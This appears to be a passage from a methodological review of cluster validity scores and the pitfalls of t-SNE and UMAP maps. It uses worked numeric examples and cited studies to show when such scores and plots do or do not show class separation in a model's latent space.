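Take two classes on a line, one with points at 0 and 2 and the other with points at 6 and 8. There are N = 4 points and K = 2 classes. The centre of a class is the mean of its points, so the centres are 1 and 7.

The silhouette starts from single points. For point i, a(i) is the mean distance to the other points in its own group. To get b(i), one takes the mean distance to each of the other groups and keeps the smallest. Then

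s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

The point at 0 is 2 away from the other point in its class and on average 7 away from the points in the other class, so it scores (7 − 2)/7 = 0.71. The point at 2 scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The two points in the other class get the same two scores, so the mean over all four points is 0.66. A point scores near 1 if its group is compact and far from the others, 0 if another group is on average just as close, and below 0 if another group is closer.

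Desgraupes (2017), in *Clustering Indices*, the manual of a software package called clusterCrit, lists 27 such scores. Besides the silhouette, they include the Davies-Bouldin, Calinski-Harabasz, Dunn and Xie-Beni indices. The Davies-Bouldin index compares the spread of two groups with the distance between their centres. If δₖ is the mean distance from the points of group k to their centre, and D(k, l) is the distance between the centres of groups k and l, then

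DB = (1/K) Σₖ maxₗ (δₖ + δₗ) / D(k, l)

For each group, the maximum comes from the other group that is hardest to tell apart from it. In the example, both spreads are 1 and the centres are 6 apart, so the index is (1 + 1)/6, or 0.33.

The Calinski-Harabasz index uses squared distances. W is the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its group. B adds up, over the groups, the number of points times the squared distance from the group's centre to the centre of all the data. Then

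CH = (B / (K − 1)) / (W / (N − K))

Each point is 1 unit from its group's centre, so W = 4. Each group's centre is 3 units from the overall centre at 4, so B = 2 × 9 + 2 × 9 = 36. The index is 36 / (4/2) = 18.

The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between two points in different groups by the largest distance between two points in the same group. Here that is 4/2 = 2.

The Xie-Beni index divides the mean squared distance from each point to its group's centre, W/N, by the squared distance between the two closest centres. That gives 1/36, or 0.028. A variant divides by the squared distance between the two closest points in different groups, which would give 1/16, or 0.063. A paper should therefore state which version it used.

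The table adds two variations. In the first, each class has 100 points, half at each of its two positions. In the second, one of the points at 8 has moved to 28.

| Score | Range | Better when | 2 points per class | 100 points per class | One of the 200 moved to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | −1 to 1 | higher | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 0 upwards | lower | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
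| Calinski-Harabasz | 0 upwards | higher | 18 | 1,782 | 598 |
| Dunn | 0 upwards | higher | 2 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Xie-Beni | 0 upwards | lower | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.083 |

The Calinski-Harabasz index rises a hundredfold when the sample grows, even though the classes stay in the same positions, because its formula includes the factor N − K, the number of points minus the number of classes. A value of 1,782 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of points. The silhouette also rises, simply because a point's only class-mate in the smaller sample was 2 away, while about half of its class-mates in the larger sample share its position.

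The last column shows the effect of one stray point in 200. It barely changes the silhouette or the Davies-Bouldin index, which average unsquared distances. It cuts the Calinski-Harabasz index to a third and triples the Xie-Beni index, because both square the distances, which magnifies large ones. The Dunn index falls by more than 90%, since it depends on only two pairs of points. Adding points to the existing classes can never raise the Dunn index, so larger samples tend to score lower.

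### Scoring the classes or scoring the groups that k-means finds

The labels in these formulas can come from people or from an algorithm. The usual algorithm is k-means, which doesn't use the class labels. It searches for k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre, and groups points that share a nearest centre.

This makes the terms confusing. Writers on clustering call the silhouette an "internal" or unsupervised measure because they usually apply it to groups that an algorithm has found. Van der Hoorn and colleagues count it as supervised because they apply the same formula to class labels, so it measures how well the classes are separated rather than how well the algorithm grouped the data.

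A researcher can also measure how well the k-means groups agree with the classes. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of points that the two groupings treat alike, by putting them together in both or apart in both. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects it for chance:

ARI = (Rand − expected Rand) / (maximum Rand − expected Rand)

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much you learn about a point's class from knowing its group. It is the mutual information of the two groupings divided by the square root of the product of their entropies. It ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

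The four points show how much the answers can differ. Suppose the points stay at 0, 2, 6 and 8, but one class now contains 0 and 6 and the other contains 2 and 8.

| Measure | Question it answers | Classes {0, 2} and {6, 8} | Classes {0, 6} and {2, 8} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of the classes | Are the classes compact and far apart? | 0.66 | −0.33 |
| Silhouette of the k-means groups | Are there compact groups of any kind? | 0.66 | 0.66 |
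| ARI | Do the k-means groups match the classes? | 1 | −0.5 |
| NMI | Do the k-means groups match the classes? | 1 | 0 |

If a paper reports only the silhouette of the k-means groups, a reader can't tell whether those groups separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The groups could instead reflect prompt length, for example, with safe and unsafe prompts thoroughly mixed in each.

Plain NMI, unlike ARI, has no correction for chance, so splitting the data into many small groups can raise it. If 100 points are divided evenly between two classes and an algorithm puts each point in its own group, the NMI is 0.39 and the ARI is 0.

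### Distance, scale and class sizes

All five scores are ratios of distances or squared distances, so multiplying every coordinate by the same number does not affect them, but most other changes do.

The choice of distance function alone can determine the silhouette score. Suppose one class has the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0), and the other has (0, 1) and (0, 10). Cosine distance ignores vector length, so the distance within each class is 0 and the silhouette is 1. With Euclidean distance the silhouette is −0.05, because (1, 0) is much closer to (0, 1) than to (10, 0). Cosine distance suits this case if vector length is irrelevant to the question, but it can't distinguish classes that differ only in length. The Calinski-Harabasz index is defined with squared Euclidean distances, so it may measure a different geometry from a cosine silhouette reported beside it.

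Cosine distance is also unreliable when one coordinate is very large in every vector. Adding a third coordinate of 100 to all four vectors leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged and carries no information about the classes. But all the vectors now point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine silhouette drops from 1 to 0.05. Subtracting the mean vector first removes the constant, but it also shifts the other two coordinates, which changes the angles between the vectors, and the score becomes −0.02. A paper that uses cosine distance should say whether it centred the vectors.

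Coordinates that vary a lot can dominate Euclidean distance. If 999 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100, that one accounts for 91% of the average squared distance between points, so the score mostly reflects that coordinate.

Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, so none dominates the distances just because it varies more. In model A from the first section, where the object's position dominated the distances, standardising raises the silhouette for shape from near 0 to about 0.36, although a linear probe classifies shape perfectly both before and after. But standardising also makes a coordinate that contains only faint noise count as much as any other.

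Class sizes matter because the usual silhouette is a mean over points. Suppose 900 safe prompts have a mean silhouette of 0.6 and 100 unsafe prompts have a mean of −0.2. The mean over points is 0.52, which looks fairly good, but the mean of the two class means is only 0.2.

Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, compared averaging the silhouette score over points with averaging it over groups. They used four artificial groups of 100 points, two of which overlapped, and both averages were 0.62. They then added 5,000 points to a group far from the rest. The overlap stayed the same, but the average over points rose by 41%, while the average over groups hardly changed. When they instead enlarged a group close to others, the average over points fell.

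Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the Python library scikit-learn offers only the silhouette score averaged over points, whereas clusterCrit averages over groups. The same vectors and labels can therefore yield two different silhouette scores. In one data set on forest types, with k-means groups of very unequal size, the two averages were 0.08 and 0.25.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend the average over groups when small groups matter, as rare diseases do in medicine. But *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) warns that this average can favour solutions with a few tiny outlier groups and hide poor structure in the rest of the data. If the groups are class labels, a class of three odd prompts would count as much as a class of 3,000 ordinary ones. Reporting the mean for each class separately avoids having to choose an average.

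Adding a class has a more predictable effect. It can only lower the silhouette of the existing points or leave it unchanged, because b(i) is the distance to the nearest other class and the new class may be nearer. If a third class with points at 3 and 5 joins the original four points, the mean silhouette falls from 0.66 to 0.17. So a score for "safe" against "unsafe" and a score for ten categories of harm aren't directly comparable, even for the same prompts.

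When an algorithm makes the groups, someone also has to choose how many to make, and the best number may depend on the score. Botta-Dukát (2023), in *A new approach for evaluating internal cluster validation indices*, grouped 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties by 13 chemical measurements. The silhouette and the Calinski-Harabasz index were best with eight groups, and the Davies-Bouldin index was best with two. The eight groups matched the varieties well (ARI 0.79), while the two groups matched them no better than chance. Three groups, the true number of varieties, also gave an ARI of about 0.

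### Why the scores prefer round groups

If one class lies on a ring of radius 1 and another on a ring of radius 3 around the same centre, a wide empty band separates them. A threshold at distance 2 from the centre classifies every point correctly.

However, only points on the inner ring have a positive silhouette. Their average distance is 1.27 to their own class and 3.08 to the other, which gives a silhouette of 0.59. A point on the outer ring is on average 3.82 from its own class, because most of that class lies across the circle, but only 3.08 from the inner ring, so its silhouette is −0.19. If the points have the same spacing on both rings, the outer ring has three times as many, and the overall mean is 0. Adding more points to the outer ring makes the mean negative.

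The scores that use centres do even worse, because both rings have the same centre. The Calinski-Harabasz index is 0, its worst value, and the Davies-Bouldin and Xie-Beni indices divide by zero. The Dunn index is 2/6, or 0.33. K-means can't recover the rings either, since it always divides two groups by a straight line. More generally, according to scikit-learn's documentation, k-means handles long or irregular clusters poorly because the quantity it minimises is based on the assumption that clusters are round and convex.

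No linear probe could separate these rings in the plane, but the scores can also fail where a linear probe succeeds. Model A, for example, consists of long parallel strips that a flat boundary separates perfectly.

Hennig (2017), in *Cluster validation by measurement of clustering characteristics relevant to the user*, attributes such conflicts to the habit of compressing several properties into one number. Small distances within groups matter if each group's centre has to represent all its members, but if the aim is to find distinct patterns, clear gaps between groups matter and a group may be long or curved. The best grouping of the same data can therefore differ between these aims.

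Hennig therefore measures the properties separately. He argues that separation concerns only where groups come near each other, so the distances between their far sides should not count. His measure takes the tenth of the points in each group that lie closest to another group and averages their distances to the nearest point outside the group. For densely filled rings, this average is 2, the full width of the empty band. Reporting it beside the mean distance within classes would show that the rings are well separated but not compact, which a silhouette of 0 does not show.

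### A class need not be a cluster

The rings at least form one connected group per class. Classes often don't, because people define them by meaning or purpose, while clusters depend on distances in a particular space. Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, show two ways in which classes and clusters differ.

A class may split into several clusters. In one synthetic example, about 3,000 points formed three tight groups, two of which had the same label. The silhouette of the two labelled classes was 0.61. K-means with three groups found the visible clusters and raised the silhouette to 0.75, but its ARI against the labels was only 0.50. K-means with two groups reproduced the labels exactly, with an ARI of 1 and a silhouette of 0.61. The two scores rank the solutions differently, and neither is wrong.

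Two classes may also share one cluster. Zhang and colleagues took the heights and weights of 400 men and women, which overlap so much that a density-based clustering algorithm put all but two people in a single cluster. The silhouette of the classes was still 0.43. A moderately high value therefore doesn't prove that the groups are separate, because two halves of one continuous cloud can produce it.

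Both problems occurred in recordings from a wrist sensor worn by people climbing and descending stairs. Part of the data for descending formed its own cluster, and the rest mixed with the data for climbing. Grouped by activity, the data had a silhouette of −0.04. K-means found two compact groups with a silhouette of 0.70, but their ARI against the activity labels was −0.07.

Labels such as "unsafe" can cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a set of medical records whose class "abnormal" combines two different spinal conditions. Similarly, "unsafe" may cover fraud, weapons and self-harm, which a language model could reasonably represent far apart. Its silhouette would then be low even if no safe prompts were near any of them. Scoring the finer categories would help distinguish such a split from real mixing. A low score shows that the classes are not compact, well-separated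 groups under the chosen distance, but not that the model fails to distinguish them.

### How well the scores work on data with known groups

*Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) tested 26 scores on artificial data with known groups, because class labels are an unreliable guide to clusters. The 16,177 data sets had 2 to 50 groups in 2 to 200 dimensions, and varied in overlap, noise, compactness and the balance of group sizes. Eight clustering algorithms then divided each data set into varying numbers of groups.

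In the main test, Simpson and colleagues used each score to rank the candidate groupings without using the true groups. They then compared that ranking with a reference ranking that combined six measures of agreement with the true groups, including ARI and NMI. They left out the cases in which no candidate was reasonably close to the true groups, about 11.5% of the total. They also repeated the test on 972 easier data sets from an earlier study, all with compact, well-separated groups.

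| Score | Picked the best grouping, easier data | Picked the best grouping, new data | Mean rank correlation with the reference, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 80% | 57% | 0.69 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 83% | 57% | 0.66 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 54% | 48% | 0.32 |
| Xie-Beni | 67% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Dunn | 63% | 40% | 0.10 |

The silhouette and the Calinski-Harabasz index were among the six best scores overall. Simpson and colleagues found no type of problem where they would choose the Davies-Bouldin or Dunn index over the alternatives. Even the best score failed to identify the best grouping in more than 40% of the harder cases.

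The ranking of the scores also changed with the data. The Davies-Bouldin index came 19th of 26 at picking the best grouping on the easier data and 7th on the new data. Ranked by correlation, the Calinski-Harabasz index fell from third to seventh on noisy data. The silhouette stayed near the top, but its correlation with the reference fell from 0.79 for compact groups to 0.59 for diffuse ones and 0.53 for overlapping ones. The clustering algorithm mattered more than the data. The silhouette ranked first for groups made by k-means and seventh for those made by single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two groups with the closest pair of points. Simpson and colleagues conclude that no score is best in general and advise using several.

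A second test kept the number of groups fixed, which is closer to the situation with class labels. The silhouette's correlation with the reference was 0.71 in data with up to 25 dimensions and 0.27 in data with more. For the Calinski-Harabasz index, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.55. This is discouraging for latent spaces with hundreds of dimensions, but part of the drop may come from the reference. Simpson and colleagues built groupings whose true order they knew, and label-based agreement measures could barely recover that order when the number of groups was fixed.

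The benchmark probably favors the familiar scores because all its groups were roughly round. Simpson and colleagues note that density-based scores, which measure whether sparse space separates crowded regions, may have an advantage on other shapes. Their results therefore don't show which score to trust when the classes in a latent space form strips or rings.

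## What a clustered map does and does not say about the original space

The groups in a t-SNE map may not exist in the latent space, even if a researcher fixed the settings in advance and the groups stay the same across seeds and perplexities. The proofs mentioned in the first section help to determine whether they do, but the proofs' conditions matter.

### Clusters that t-SNE is sure to show

An early guarantee comes from Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*. They define a cluster through t-SNE's similarities pᵢⱼ and not through distances. For a cluster C in a data set of n points, every pair of points in C must satisfy

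pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10 n |C|)

where |C| is the number of points in the cluster. This is about a tenth of the similarity each pair would have if every point divided its similarity evenly among the members of its cluster. The dots must also start close to the origin, and the exaggeration factor times the step size must lie in a certain range. The standard settings meet that requirement up to roughly 20,000 points.

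Under these conditions, early exaggeration shrinks each cluster's dots into a small ball exponentially fast. The ball is smaller when the cluster is less similar to the others. The theorem doesn't rule out two balls landing in the same place, although Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely from a random start.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled out such mergers for round, well-separated clusters. Their conditions use a number γ for the whole data set and a typical squared distance b for each cluster:

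- Round: no two points in the cluster have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Well separated: two points from different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their clusters' b values.

Each cluster must also have at least a tenth as many points as the average cluster. With suitable settings, at least 99% of random starts then produce a map in which each dot is at least twice as far from every dot in other clusters as from any dot in its own.

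The proof follows the centre of each cluster during early exaggeration. The centres start a small distance apart because the random starting positions differ, and they barely move while the clusters around them shrink. So the gaps that the theorem guarantees come from the random start. The gaps show that the clusters are distinct, but the width of a gap doesn't show how far apart the clusters are in the data.

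The theorem also assumes settings far from ordinary use. The number of clusters must be much smaller than the fifth root of the number of points, so ten clusters would need far more than 100,000 points. For two clusters and 10,000 points, the exaggeration factor must be well above 3,600, while standard programs use 12.

Yang, Chen and Corander (*t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, 2021) checked both sets of conditions on two artificial and seven real data sets that other researchers regard as having clear clusters. None of the data sets fully satisfied them. At the default perplexity of 30, Linderman and Steinerberger's condition failed for 10% of the within-cluster pairs in one set of object photographs, 30% in a small set of handwritten digits and 90% in space shuttle data. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed for more than half of the pairs in every data set,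 at every value of γ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰.

The perplexity explains part of this. At perplexity 30, t-SNE assigns most of a point's similarity to a few dozen other points and almost none to the rest of a 1,000-point cluster. Raising the perplexity to 500 reduced the violations in the small digit set to 0.14%. But Yang and colleagues report that larger perplexities blurred the boundaries between clusters until only one big clump remained.

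Because of these failures, an author can't cite the theorems in support of a particular map without checking the conditions. t-SNE can still find the clusters when the conditions fail, since they are sufficient but not necessary, and it is well known for separating handwritten digits.

The theorems also cover some clusters that most people would not call far apart. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, Arora and colleagues need the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while each cloud has a radius of about d^(1/2). In 10,000 dimensions, that is a distance of 10 between clouds of radius 100. They also prove that when two clouds have the same centre and one is 1.5 to 10 times as wide as the other, t-SNE shows the narrower one as a group. No flat boundary separates two such clouds, so a visible group in a map doesn't imply that a linear probe could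 pick it out.

### The same map from data with almost no separation

Linderman and Steinerberger also state that the number of disjoint clusters in the map is a lower bound on the number in the data, but this result applies only if the data already satisfy their conditions. For data of unknown structure, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* proves that the strength of the clusters cannot be inferred from the map.

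The proof depends on a simple property of the formula for t-SNE's similarities. Suppose one adds the same constant C to every squared distance between points. The formula becomes

p(j|i) = exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The search for the bandwidth σᵢ therefore gives the same value as before, and every pᵢⱼ is unchanged. t-SNE uses only the pᵢⱼ from the data, so each possible map has the same loss as before. With the same initialization, t-SNE produces the same picture.

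We can add a constant to the squared distances between points by giving each point a coordinate of its own. For example, the classes {0, 2} and {6, 8} on a line have four points in total, so we add four coordinates. The first point gets the value √50 in the first new coordinate and 0 in the others, the second point gets √50 in the second, and so on. Any two points now differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

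The two points in each class were 2 apart and are now √104, or about 10.2, apart. The points at 0 and 8 were 8 apart and are now √164, or about 12.8, apart. The distances within and between classes are now similar, so the silhouette drops.

| Constant added to every squared distance | Distance within each class | Mean distance from the point at 0 to the other class | Silhouette | t-SNE similarities |
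|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 0.66 | – |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 0.44 | unchanged |
| 100 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 0.13 | unchanged |
| 10,000 | 100.02 | 100.25 | 0.002 | unchanged |

A constant of 100 also lowers the Calinski-Harabasz index from 18 to 1.7 and the Dunn index from 2 to 1.06. Both approach 1 as the constant grows.

For any data set, one can construct another whose silhouette is any smaller fraction of the original's and whose t-SNE solutions are exactly the same at every perplexity. The paper proves, for example, that a map with a perfect silhouette of 1 can be an optimal map for data whose silhouette is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.001. It also constructs such a data set for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, and the t-SNE maps of the two sets are hard to tell apart.

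Nearly identical data sets can also produce very different maps. As the constant grows, every data set approaches a regular simplex, an arrangement in which all points are equally far apart. Very different data sets can therefore become almost identical without any change to their maps. The paper started from 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced strikingly different maps.

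A latent space with 1,000 axes can't give each of 5,000 prompts its own coordinate, but random noise has nearly the same effect, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Adding 1,000 coordinates of independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.22, increases every squared distance by about 100, give or take about 4.5. Two models could differ in this way, with the same arrangement of classes but different amounts of unrelated variation, and their t-SNE plots would look alike.

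UMAP has a similar limitation. It subtracts the distance to each point's nearest neighbour before it computes similarities, so adding a constant to every distance (not every squared distance, as with t-SNE) leaves its similarities unchanged. Adding 100 to each distance between the four points would lower their silhouette to 0.04. The conference slides for *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* caution against switching to UMAP, because tests showed similar failures.

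### Why scores should not be computed on the map

The first version of the paper opens with 100 points in 100 dimensions. Their t-SNE map shows two tight groups far apart. Three cluster scores for these groups differ greatly between the map and the original data.

| Score | On the t-SNE map | On the original vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.918 | 0.006 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 5,590 | 1.61 |
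| Dunn | 3.65 | 0.998 |

The silhouette score computed from the map's coordinates would indicate almost perfect separation, although the score computed from the original vectors is close to 0.

A cluster score computed on a t-SNE map can change even when a score computed on the original vectors would not. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* used t-SNE to map 2,225 BBC articles on five subjects, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. It then added 220 artificial points, drew a new map, and scored only the dots of the original articles. Their silhouette score fell by half. The articles' vectors had not changed, so any score computed on those vectors would have stayed the same.

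A map score can rank two models in the opposite order from their latent-space silhouettes. Suppose model P has a higher map score than model Q, and both have positive silhouettes in their latent spaces. Adding a large enough constant to the squared distances between P's latent points lowers P's silhouette below Q's without changing either map.

A cluster score used to compare models has to be computed from the latent vectors. A silhouette score computed from the two t-SNE coordinates adds no independent evidence, because the plot already shows those coordinates.

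### Clusters that vanish

t-SNE can hide real clusters as well as show false ones. In the example mentioned earlier, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* used 400 points from two well-separated Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and adding a single point at their mean destroyed the two-cluster map. The BBC experiment relies on the same weakness, with 220 added points.

In so many dimensions, all points are nearly the same distance apart. Suppose the squared distances are about 0.95 within a cluster and 1.05 between clusters. Subtracting the same constant from every squared distance does not affect t-SNE, so we can subtract 0.95 from each, leaving about 0 within clusters and 0.1 between them. This contrast is sharp, so t-SNE draws two groups.

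The squared distance from the mean to each point is about half the squared distance between points. With the mean in the data set, one can subtract only about 0.475 before some squared distance reaches zero, which leaves about 0.475 within clusters and 0.575 between them. The difference is still 0.1, but it is now small compared with the gap between these squared distances and those to the mean. The mean is now the nearest neighbour of every other point and links the clusters.

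The paper proves an extreme version of this for the lowest possible perplexity, where t-SNE uses only each point's nearest neighbour. One data set has a silhouette score of 0 and another has a score of 0.42, but once a single point is added to each, t-SNE has exactly the same solutions for both.

A set of prompts may include generic or nearly empty ones whose vectors lie close to the mean. These could have a similar effect to a point at the exact mean, which is unlikely to be added by accident. If the classes merge in one model's map, a researcher could look for points that are among the nearest neighbours of a very large share of the others, and redraw the map without them.

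Yang and colleagues also found t-SNE maps that missed clusters in ordinary data. Their five examples range from 58,000 space shuttle measurements to 11 million simulated particle collisions. They sorted each table of similarities by cluster label and saw dense blocks along the diagonal, so most strong similarities linked points in the same cluster. These similarities were computed before t-SNE placed any points, yet the maps showed a diamond full of small fragments, a ball or a tangle.

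On the three smallest data sets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, a lighter-tailed similarity function in the map, and two other optimisation algorithms. None of these changes revealed the main clusters. One optimiser reached a lower loss on all three data sets, but its maps were no better. Stochastic cluster embedding, a different method, did show the clusters, although its maps had a higher t-SNE loss than the maps t-SNE produced. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is the loss, since a better optimiser would only move the map further from the useful one.

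They did not test late exaggeration, which Kobak and Berens recommend for very large data sets and which might have helped. Their result therefore applies most strongly to standard t-SNE on large data sets, and less strongly to the few thousand prompts in a typical language model figure. But it is enough to show that a map without clear groups isn't evidence that the latent space lacks them. If a baseline model's classes don't form groups in the plot, t-SNE may have lost groups that exist in the latent space.

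### Outliers that blend in

A t-SNE map can also hide how extreme an outlier is. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* scores a point by the width of the widest empty band between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if their diameter is less than 1). A point 50 diameters away would score 50. The paper proves that in a t-SNE map of a large data set, no point can score above about 3, however extreme it is in the original data. In the paper's tests, scores in the maps rarely exceeded 0.2.

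The bound follows from how t-SNE scales neighbourhoods. An outlier has no close neighbours, so t-SNE widens its bandwidth until enough distant points count as neighbours. Those points then attract the outlier's dot as any neighbours would. All dots in the plane share one scale, so t-SNE can give the outlier its required similarity only by placing its dot near some of theirs.

The effect appeared in a dataset of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent transactions apart from the legitimate ones, but t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP also hid outliers in the paper's tests and tended to put them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often left them at the edge. If a language model represents a rare kind of prompt very differently from all others, a map could hide that difference in the same way.

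### Testing how firmly each dot is in its place

Some of these errors have effects that one can measure without labels. t-SNE arranges a fixed set of dots together and has no formula for placing a new one. Liu and colleagues therefore add one input, freeze all the existing dots, and find the position in the plane that minimises the loss for the new dot alone. Repeating this for every possible input gives a function from the latent space to the map, which they call the LOO-map (for "leave one out").

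This function has jumps, which cause the two faults seen earlier in Liu and colleagues' maps of overlapping Gaussians. They call the jumps that cause false gaps "overconfidence-inducing" discontinuities, and the ones that cause small fragments at low perplexity "fracture-inducing" discontinuities.

Each kind has its own score. The perturbation score measures how far an input's dot moves when the input changes by a moderate amount. A high value means the dot could easily have landed in another group. The singularity score measures how sensitive the dot's position is to an infinitesimal change in the input, and many high values indicate fractures.

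Liu and colleagues applied t-SNE to an image classifier's features for photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. The map placed some ambiguous photographs, for which the classifier divided its probability among several classes, in well-separated clusters as if they were clear cases. Many of these photographs had high perturbation scores. In a plot of safe and unsafe prompts, the same score could show whether the white gap between the two colours separates prompts that differ greatly or divides a continuous range of borderline requests.

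The method assumes that adding or removing one point hardly moves the other dots. Liu and colleagues checked this by deleting points from two simulated and two real data sets. The layout changed by about 3% to 7% of its overall size, and usually by less in larger samples. The point at the mean of two Gaussians is a clear exception, because it rearranges the whole map. So the scores are a reasonable check for ordinary data, but they can miss problems caused by a few points with many neighbours. They also assess only the map, which would still lack the information about distances that the common constant removes, even if every score were low.

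### What a map preserves

The impostor data sets are weaker evidence against t-SNE than they first appear. Adding a constant to every squared distance keeps the distances in the same order, so each point has the same nearest neighbour, second-nearest neighbour, and so on. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore make the same mistakes on both data sets. If a "cluster" means a set of points that are one another's neighbours, the impostor is as clustered as the original, and t-SNE should draw both the same way. The two data sets differ only in how much closer each point is to its neighbours than to other points.

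In high dimensions, two groups can be easy to separate and still have a silhouette score near zero. Take two round Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 20 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the centres is 10 standard deviations from each, so it would almost never misclassify a point. Yet two points from the same cloud are typically 63.2 apart and two from different clouds 66.3, which gives a silhouette of only 0.05. A map with two distinct groups would represent these clouds better than the silhouette does.

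In this example, 1,999 of the 2,000 dimensions contain only noise, and together they add nearly the same amount to every squared distance. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* acknowledges that the invariance lets t-SNE disregard such noise. In its experiments, t-SNE maps of two Gaussians looked much the same in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, although the distances in the data became more equal as the dimension grew. According to the conference slides, Lee and Verleysen had discovered the invariance in earlier work. The title of their 2011 paper presents it as an advantage that helps t-SNE "circumvent distance concentration", the tendency of distances in high-dimensional data to become nearly equal.

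A map with a silhouette of 0.9 and vectors with a silhouette near 0 do not necessarily contradict each other, because the map can show two real groups while misrepresenting how far apart they are. To check whether the groups are real, one can count how many of each point's nearest neighbours in the latent space belong to its own class. This share doesn't depend on the map, and adding the same constant to all the squared distances doesn't change it. If the share is close to 100% for both classes, the groups exist in the latent space as separate neighbourhoods. If it is near the share expected by chance, the groups are an artefact of the map.

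### The dispute over using such maps

Researchers who agree on these facts still disagree about whether the maps are worth drawing. Much of the argument has been in biology, where t-SNE and UMAP plots of single cells are very common. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that both methods are unreliable for exploring data. According to the summary of their evidence in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, the maps severely distorted distances and often misrepresented both neighbourhoods and clusters. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) argued the opposite in a paper whose title includes the phrase "2D embeddings of single-cell data do make sense".

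How much a map must preserve depends on its purpose. In the test by Kobak and Berens described earlier, t-SNE lost most of each point's nearest neighbours. One defence is that a lost neighbour is often replaced by another member of the same group, which hardly matters to someone looking for types of cell. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma argued in 2025 that some loss is unavoidable, because any method that draws data in a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods in most data sets.

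A biologist who uses the map to choose which cells to examine next loses some laboratory time to a false group, but the follow-up experiment will expose the error. A paper that compares two latent spaces usually has no such follow-up. The map is its evidence for how far apart the classes are, and the constant removes that information. The defence of maps as tools for exploration therefore gives little support to using them as evidence in such a comparison.

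### How often researchers misuse the maps

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews how visualisation researchers use these methods. A search of the field's main journals and conferences since 2008 found 312 papers, of which the review kept the 136 that used an existing method to map data. Two coders recorded which method each paper used, for what task and with what justification. At first they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they settled their differences in three rounds of discussion.

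Jeon and colleagues then used earlier experiments and user studies to judge which methods suit which tasks. They counted a paper as misuse if it used a method for a task the method doesn't support.

| Task | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and multidimensional scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Find a point's neighbours | suitable | less suitable |
| Find outliers | suitable | less suitable |
| Find clusters | suitable | less suitable |
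| Compare distances between points | unsuitable | suitable |
| Judge how well classes separate | unsuitable | suitable |
| Compare distances between clusters | unsuitable | suitable |
| Compare how dense clusters are | unsuitable | suitable |

Jeon and colleagues describe judging class separation as looking at how distinct colour-coded classes are. They note that authors often do this to show how a trained model tells classes apart, which is how the figures at issue here are used. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP can show whether classes mix, but cite several studies in which the maps exaggerated the distance between classes. Multidimensional scaling and PCA, by contrast, are designed to preserve the distances between all pairs of points.

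t-SNE appeared in 75 of the 136 papers and UMAP in 31. t-SNE accounted for the largest number of misuses, and UMAP had the highest share of misuse among the four main methods. Misuse was common for the other two as well, at around 50%. For the three tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP, most papers chose an appropriate method, but for the other four tasks far fewer did. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. Nearly all the studies also left out their settings, such as perplexity and seed, so readers could not have repeated the maps.

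Interviews with 12 researchers who regularly use such maps suggest why this continues. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated classes or clusters, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they expected reviewers to question anything less familiar. Five had followed colleagues' advice, and two had asked ChatGPT.

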